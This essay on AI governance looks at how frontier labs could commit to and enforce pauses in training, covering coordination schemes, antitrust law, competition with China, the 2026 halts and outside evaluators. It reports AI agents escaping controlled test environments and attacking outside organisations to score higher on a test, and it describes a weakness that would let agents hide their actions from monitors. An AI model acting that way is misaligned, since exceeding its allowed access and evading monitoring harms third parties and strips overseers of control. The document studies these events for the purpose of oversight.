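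Secrecy would protect signatories if the pledge never took effect, but would do little for them if it did. They might then lose their jobs, and foreign staff on some American visas would have only 60 days to find a new sponsor. Verifying that signatories work at a lab without alerting the lab is also difficult. The proposal covers seven American and Chinese companies, and the walkout would not happen at any of them if even one had too few signatures. Even so, the number of signatures could show how many researchers would make a personal sacrifice to slow down, which open letters don't show.

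### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper for GovAI, worked out a scheme in which one lab's dangerous finding halts work at all of them. It has five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and deploying similar models, restricts access to those it has already deployed, and stops publishing related research.
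3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, and adds safeguards. A third party should probably oversee this work.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

If Eastlake's model failed a test, Northfield would have to halt work on similar models even if its own had passed every test. This makes sense if similar training produces similar dangers, but Alaga and Schuett do not define "similar". A broad definition would halt harmless work, while a narrow one would let Northfield avoid the halt by making small changes to its design.

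Developers could follow the scheme voluntarily, sign a contract with one another, use the same auditor, or obey a law. A voluntary scheme would be easiest to start but would rely on public pressure. A contract could include fines, though a lab might pay the fine and carry on. In the two-lab game, a fine worth 2 units would reduce the payoff from cheating to 4 − 5*d*, where *d* is the chance of detection, so a chance above 20 percent would be enough to deter cheating.

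Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising. It would run the same tests on every lab's models, tell the other labs when a model failed, and decide when work could resume. That should make the tests more consistent and less biased. But labs might hesitate to give one organisation that much power, especially since a pause could cost them billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett also think the law should eventually require pauses.

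The scheme also gives labs new ways to cheat. A leader could fake a dangerous finding to hold its competitors back, and a trailing lab might trigger a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. Like Stein-Perlman, they warn that progress stored up during a pause could arrive all at once, so the pause has to slow research as well as deployment.

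### The calls for coordination in 2026

Amodei's September essay comes closer to this scheme than earlier appeals by lab leaders, but he didn't propose a halt. He wrote that pacing meant giving companies enough time to make models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception or loss of control. Current models are a much better subject for such research.

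The Anthropic co-founder's plan has three steps. Each lab would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should work on voluntary standards alongside legislation, because passing laws takes time.

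The law firm Holland & Knight suggests how labs might agree on a shared stop condition. If a model could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain rate, its developer would have to obtain specified alignment certifications before continuing. But the labs had not yet chosen the rate or the certifications, and Berkowitz doubted that they even agreed on what "slow" meant.

Pachocki's essay of 22 November offered perplexity as a possible measure, and Altman backed the idea of common limits, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The essay did not announce an agreement between companies or a rule in force, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

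Altman and Brockman's post of 30 November made the competitive reasoning explicit. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company gave this cost as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind competitors. The pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop some work without such standards.

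The post still leaves out most of what a shared stop condition needs. OpenAI doesn't give the figures for perplexity and monitorability, or say how many labs have to agree before the first limit applies. It also doesn't say who would check the labs or act if one crossed the limit. This leaves *d* unknown in the two-lab game, so Northfield couldn't tell whether Eastlake had good reason to keep its promise. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will require judgement, which makes it more important to say who will interpret them.

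In a statement quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman said that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. He may be right, but labs can't write such a limit into an agreement until someone has a procedure for setting it.

### Antitrust law

Labs that agreed on all this might be violating antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on the subject, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. For others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

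A promise by rival labs to develop models more slowly closely resembles an agreement to restrict output. The firm thinks safety reasons would be unlikely to justify such an agreement if a court put it in the stricter category. A court would view labs more favorably if they invested in safety research together but chose their own timetables, though that arrangement would not include an agreement to halt.

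The European Union also forbids agreements that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest that labs could each commit to pause without discussing it with each other. An auditor could tell each lab about a failed test so that the labs never spoke directly. These methods might help, but labs that can't discuss their plans will find it harder to agree on a trigger or reassure each other that they will halt.

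On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow development. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem*, an AI-written analysis published by Hetzscholdt (2026), argues that the antitrust theory is credible but that the plaintiffs will struggle to show that such a recent pact has already harmed consumers.

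AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose structured safety talks instead.

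These critics are probably right about a lot of safety work. In a 2014 joint statement, the two antitrust agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats, and labs could share information about jailbreaks in much the same way. But the statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop a product or when to release it. Kanter's answer therefore does more to help labs share a test than to help them halt together when a model fails it.

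Labs have several possible forms of legal shelter:

- They could ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter saying whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The head of its antitrust division has offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. A letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.
- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial for pacing agreements.
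- Congress could pass a narrow exemption for halts that meet stated conditions.
- A law or regulator could impose the same limits on every lab, so that the labs would not have to agree with one another.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks existing law gives labs more room for collective safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The White House accord of September may also have helped. In *AI #188*, thezvi read it as permission for labs to meet and agree on safety standards. But the accord is not a statute, and a court hearing a private suit might give it little weight.

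Uniform regulation would avoid most of the antitrust problem, and Amodei considers it the most effective method because it would also cover unwilling labs. Some critics see this position as self-interested. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the burden would fall hardest on new companies, while established ones could afford it. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have similar worries about an antitrust waiver.

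The effect on competition depends on the rule. Expensive audits could keep small companies out of the market, while a shared ceiling on capability might let companies below it catch up as the leaders waited. Regulators could reduce the risk of a cartel by applying the ceiling only to the most capable models and banning any agreement on prices or customers.

### China and the case against slowing down

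The Trump administration's main objection is that China would catch up. Trump has opposed calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, similarly warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their appeals were an attempt to capture regulators or influence the election.

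Sacks's challenge is reasonable for steps a lab can take alone, and Altman agreed that companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. But the challenge isn't a fair test of whether a lab sincerely wants a joint halt, because in the two-lab game a lab could want both labs to halt and still refuse to halt alone.

Amodei accepts part of the argument about China. He says that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than the American lead allows. By ChinaTalk's estimate, that lead would allow a delay of about six months. A halt that waited for a new way to monitor the strongest models could easily last longer.

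American labs would lose less of their lead by halting if Chinese labs slowed down too. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding behind the leader. If American labs delayed releasing their models by six months, Chinese labs would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. However, delaying release wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside American labs. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow it. The United States would then lose part of its lead but, according to ChinaTalk, would probably remain ahead.

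Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If each step up in capability takes three times as much computing power as the last, that advantage is worth two steps (3 × 3 = 9). American labs could then give up two-thirds of their computing power, lose one step, and still have three times as much as China. Parrack recognises that this could go wrong if China pooled its computing power while American companies remained divided, or if export controls failed.

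The controls already have gaps. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese companies can rent advanced American chips remotely from data centres in Southeast Asia, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot have narrowed the capability gap. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that worries about China were overblown, partly because its companies had less incentive to build frontier language models, but that reason now looks weak.

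Some people doubt that the US and China are racing in the way Washington imagines. Transformer says there is evidence that the story rests on misconceptions about China's priorities, and that repeating it has undermined cooperation. The companies telling it may also want government contracts or lighter regulation. But even if they exaggerate China's ambitions, Chinese labs could overtake American ones during a long halt.

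Amodei's solution is an agreement with China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes his proposed levels of agreement. The easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models for agreed risks before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

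He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, which makes such an agreement harder to reach. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it wouldn't limit what either side may train. Until they agree on such limits, an American lab that cites China as a reason not to halt should say how long it could halt before losing its lead. On ChinaTalk's estimate, that could be several months, far longer than Anthropic's 14-day waiting period.

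## Whether a lab can be held to its condition

Frontier labs halted some of their work at least four times in 2026. They had no agreement with each other to do so, and in most cases no published rule required it, so a lab can stop without having promised to. But these halts were short, three of the four followed security failures, and the labs themselves decided when to end them.

### The halts of 2026

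The best-known failure happened in July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. The agents broke out of a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four services that OpenAI did not name, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. They were trying to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

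OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Before the attack, it had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. It estimates that its wider monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

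Anthropic had similar trouble. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In mid-August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later it revealed that it had paused some training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The two statements may be compatible, because Anthropic paused only some of its reinforcement learning, but the first gave no indication that any training had stopped or was about to.

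| Halt | Cause | Scope | Length | Release condition | Who checked | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer (announced 18 August) | Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level | Reinforcement learning on the latest models; the largest planned run; Astra work below a new security standard | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Hardened research systems, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI | Partly, for Astra |
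| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after a test attack, with better monitoring and shutdown | OpenAI, using its own agents as attackers | No |
| Anthropic, summer | Attacks by AI agents | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks | None known | No outsider known | No |
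| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Anthropic | No |

OpenAI's September halt ended on 1 October. The company had sent teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before resuming training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

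This is better evidence than a list of completed repairs, because the attack could fail and in an important sense did. However, "trivially" does not rule out a route that takes some effort. A stricter release condition would have required a second attack after the repairs, with a stated number of attempts and no escapes. OpenAI also waited until 23 October to say it had resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, outsiders could reasonably have believed the halt was still in effect.

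Anthropic's delay is even harder to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The newsletter also says that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The disclosure makes the delay more believable, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but it doesn't specify what has to improve by January. WPXI reports that Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied.

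### What voluntary halts can prove

The labs' conduct is evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for one lab to halt alone. Both companies gave up time while rivals were close, and Lotz notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that both have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage.

But the labs lost little compared with what they might lose in the halts a stop condition could require. If ability doubles every four months, OpenAI gave up at most about 6 percent growth in its 11-day halt in September, and Anthropic gave up at most about 27 percent in its six-week delay. A year's halt would mean giving up an eightfold increase, which a lab may refuse to do even if it accepts the smaller losses.

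The record also includes only halts that labs disclosed. Nobody knows how often a lab's staff saw a worrying result and carried on. Northfield's four halt announcements would look the same whether its staff had seen four worrying results or 40.

It is also easier to agree on halting after an incident. The Hugging Face attack had a victim and made the danger obvious to OpenAI's leaders. A rise in a test score has no victim and doesn't make the danger obvious, but it may be the only warning of some dangers.

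An earlier case involved a written rule but no incident. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release for almost a week of tests, which found the model less dangerous than staff had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says he called the decision painful. The scaling policy then in force required the company to weaken a model or postpone its release if it couldn't put the required protections in place immediately. Amodei might have waited anyway, but the policy gave his staff a recognised reason to ask for a delay before any attack had happened.

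### OpenAI's rule and GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the best test so far of a halt clause that a lab wrote before it needed one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to "halt further development" until a Critical standard existed. In cybersecurity, this requirement applied to any model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. A separate passage required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model.

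OpenAI then did the following:

- On 7 August it said that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
- On 18 August it reported that some Astra training met the new controls, while a significant number of jobs remained paused.
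- On 28 August it restarted the large reinforcement-learning run it had been holding back.
- On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.
- On 3 September it began the release.

Whether OpenAI followed the rule depends on when the duty to halt began. On a lenient reading, it began with the formal finding on 1 September. By then OpenAI had described the safeguards it thought a Critical model needed, so the rule no longer required a halt. On a strict reading, the duty began on 7 August, because the framework also called for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecast would reach the Critical level. On that reading, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra from that date until a Critical standard existed, but some development continued.

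The strict reading is closer to the purpose of the rule, because Astra was presumably about as dangerous on 7 August as when OpenAI finished measuring it. But the framework required a "halt" only for models that had reached the Critical level, and the milder duty for those that might, so OpenAI has a defensible case that it kept to the text. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was slowing development as the framework required, although the framework's word for a Critical model was "halt".

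It is also unclear what counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using the model for serious hacking, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These are sensible aims, but they have no pass marks. OpenAI's published results were good. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers gave each model a very hard hacking task and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

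Yet about one attempt in 12 still got past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI didn't say what rate would have been too high. OpenAI's classifiers and monitors may stop most of the remaining attempts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. But without a stated limit, an outsider can agree that Astra was much safer than Sol and still not know whether it met a Critical standard.

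OpenAI had expected to avoid this difficulty. In April 2025 it wrote that it would update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, 11 days after its warning about Astra. The threshold OpenAI quoted on 1 September was almost word for word the same as in 2025.

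The framework left the decision with people who wanted to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI did not mention the board in its posts about Astra that August or on 1 September.

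The rule still had some effect. OpenAI had to compare Astra with a description it had written 16 months earlier, and it published the unwelcome result and delayed parts of the model's development. A lab with no threshold could have called Astra its best hacking model yet without comparing it with any standard. Northfield could make the same clause more effective by stating that a danger it can't rule out counts as one it has found, and by writing the pass marks before it trains the model.

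### Broken promises and honest ones

Williams and Freund, among others, defended Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause commitment. They preferred candour to a promise the company was unlikely to keep, and OpenAI's handling of Astra gives their view some support. A company under pressure may reinterpret or rewrite a rule if following it would do the company too much harm. Anthropic later delayed its next model though it had no duty to, which suggests that a lab's leaders can be careful without a hard rule.

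Critics thought the company had kept its promise only until doing so might have required a sacrifice. Employees had described the policy as binding, and some outsiders had trusted the company partly for that reason. The company was candid in February, but those people could not take back what they had given by then, such as their work or their political support.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of trust. Someone can trust Anthropic's leaders to make careful decisions without trusting their written promises. The defenders have a good case for trusting the leaders' decisions, but the critics are right to distrust the promises, and the defenders' own argument supports the critics here. If Anthropic would never have kept its old promise when doing so required a large sacrifice, people should also trust its newer promises less.

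Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain why he thinks he would notice if this became true and then act on it. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. A clear answer would let readers separate Amodei's doubts about rivals from his belief that scaling is worth the risk, and learn what evidence might change his mind.

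Neither kind of honesty lets the public make a lab stop. For that, someone other than the lab's leaders must be able to find out that the condition has been met, and either prevent the lab from continuing or penalize it if it does.

### Reputation and staff

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, 11 days after the company's stock market debut. Tech Trenches cautions that an index provider was adding the stock that same day, which forced some funds to buy it. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors like safety, but it suggests that they did not see the delay as a serious loss. They might react differently to a halt with no end date.

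Reputational pressure works best when a lab breaks a clear promise. It does little when the promise is vague, since the lab can always say that it kept to what it meant. It also depends on someone reporting the breach, and often only employees know about it.

Staff have considerable power because labs compete for them, and a lab would find it hard to scale if many of its researchers refused to work on a training run. Several OpenAI researchers signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared a coming burst of AI progress to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that labs had to coordinate to slow down.

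OpenAI's framework lets employees report suspected violations and request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendations. These rights are valuable, but an employee needs a specific rule to compare the results with. If Northfield promises to halt when novices using its model succeed twice as often as those without it, a junior scientist who sees a ratio of 2.3 knows that training should stop. A promise to scale responsibly would give the scientist no threshold to check that ratio against. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks from retaliation when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. It would protect that scientist, but it wouldn't require anyone to act on the report.

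### Boards and trusts

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave some power to people who are supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. By 2023 Anthropic planned to hand control of its board to what became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control of its business, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The business would become a public benefit corporation, which has to consider its mission as well as its shareholders.

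These arrangements mainly give directors permission to halt. A director who votes for a costly pause can cite the mission to an angry shareholder. But a duty to consider both the mission and shareholders' interests rarely settles which should take priority. Directors who believe that a leading, careful lab makes the world safer can approve almost any training run with a clear conscience.

A lab's directors can also release it from its own rule. Anthropic's board approved the rewrite that removed the pause, after consulting the Trust. Northfield could reduce this risk by giving its trustees a veto over any change that makes a halt less likely, and by paying for technical advisers who don't report to the chief executive. Without them, the trustees would have to rely on the managers' account of why the tests were wrong.

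### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators could supply the facts that boards and the public lack. After the July attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they note every place where OpenAI removed something important to their conclusions. That is a good rule, because readers at least learn where information is missing. But the three were investigating how the agents had behaved, and their visit was not an approval to resume training.

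A separate review by METR and Redwood shows why labs need outside checks. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but in October METR and Redwood said they had not verified this. A lab could easily make outside verification part of its release condition, so that ending a halt doesn't depend on trusting the lab's own assurance.

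Amodei promised evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Mowshowitz says that neither lab has fully delivered, partly because full access would expose trade secrets and be expensive and annoying to provide. Some limits are reasonable, since an evaluator can check whether a model passed a test without knowing every detail of how it was trained. But evaluators do need to see failed tests, computing schedules and the messages in which staff discuss whether a trigger has been met. With the schedules, an evaluator at Anthropic could answer the complaint that nobody can tell whether pretraining has really been delayed.

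An evaluator who can only observe can't stop a run, so Northfield could agree that training stops automatically when its evaluators report that the trigger has been met, and that only a public vote of the board can restart it. The evaluators would also need a fixed term and guaranteed payment, because a lab that can dismiss them at any time can use that power to influence them.

### Contracts

A contract can make a lab pay for breaking its commitment. Suppose a lab deposits money with an independent foundation and loses it if the foundation proves that the lab kept training when it was required to halt. If continuing is worth $2 billion to the lab, and the foundation has a 60 percent chance of proving a breach, the deposit must exceed $2 billion ÷ 0.6, or about $3.3 billion, for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. Few boards would agree to a deposit that large, but a smaller one would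 still help in cases where the lab had less to gain.

The other party must want to enforce the contract. A customer or investor who profits when Northfield continues scaling could waive the penalty, so a foundation set up for this purpose would be a better choice. Its trustees would have to be required to claim the money and have no power to forgive the breach.

Northfield could instead agree that its cloud provider will cut off the chips for a training run once the evaluators report a breach. This would prevent the dangerous act, whereas a fine would only punish it. The arrangement would work poorly if the provider owned shares in the lab, and it would not cover a lab with its own data centres.

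### What the law requires

American states and the European Union have started to give labs' frameworks legal force. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53.

| Law or code | Does it require a halt? | Must a lab follow its own framework? | Main disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | The framework, changes to it, and serious incidents |
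| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes | The framework, and serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories that judge a model's risks unacceptable | Yes, for signatories | The framework and reports on models, to the EU's AI Office |

SB 53 lets each large developer decide what its framework says and then requires it to comply. California's attorney general can in principle enforce a stop condition if the framework contains one, but the law doesn't require one. This rewards vague drafting, because a policy that says a lab "may" pause development is much harder to violate than one that says it will halt. The fines are also tiny for the industry. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, and Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares in November.

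Labs can also choose which of their documents the law covers. Anthropic keeps its compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise made only in the policy may not be enforceable under SB 53. Anyone relying on a lab's promise to halt should check which document contains it.

New York nearly went further. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Even the ban would not have stopped training or internal use, the activities in which OpenAI's agents caused trouble in 2026.

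The EU code of practice comes closest to a stop condition. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. The company writes the criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the code is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which also applies to companies that don't sign. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is enough to affect a decision.

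None of these texts prevents a lab from rewriting its framework just before a model reaches a threshold. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Northfield could therefore remove the threshold the day after a bad test result and wait up to 30 days to explain why. The EU code requires signatories to record what they changed and why, and to give the AI Office the new version within five working days. The AI Office could then at least object while the model was still in training.

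Legislators could close most of this gap without choosing any thresholds themselves. They could require that a weaker framework apply only to training runs that begin at least 90 days after the lab publishes it. Northfield could still correct a foolish rule, but its current run would remain subject to the rule in force when that run began.
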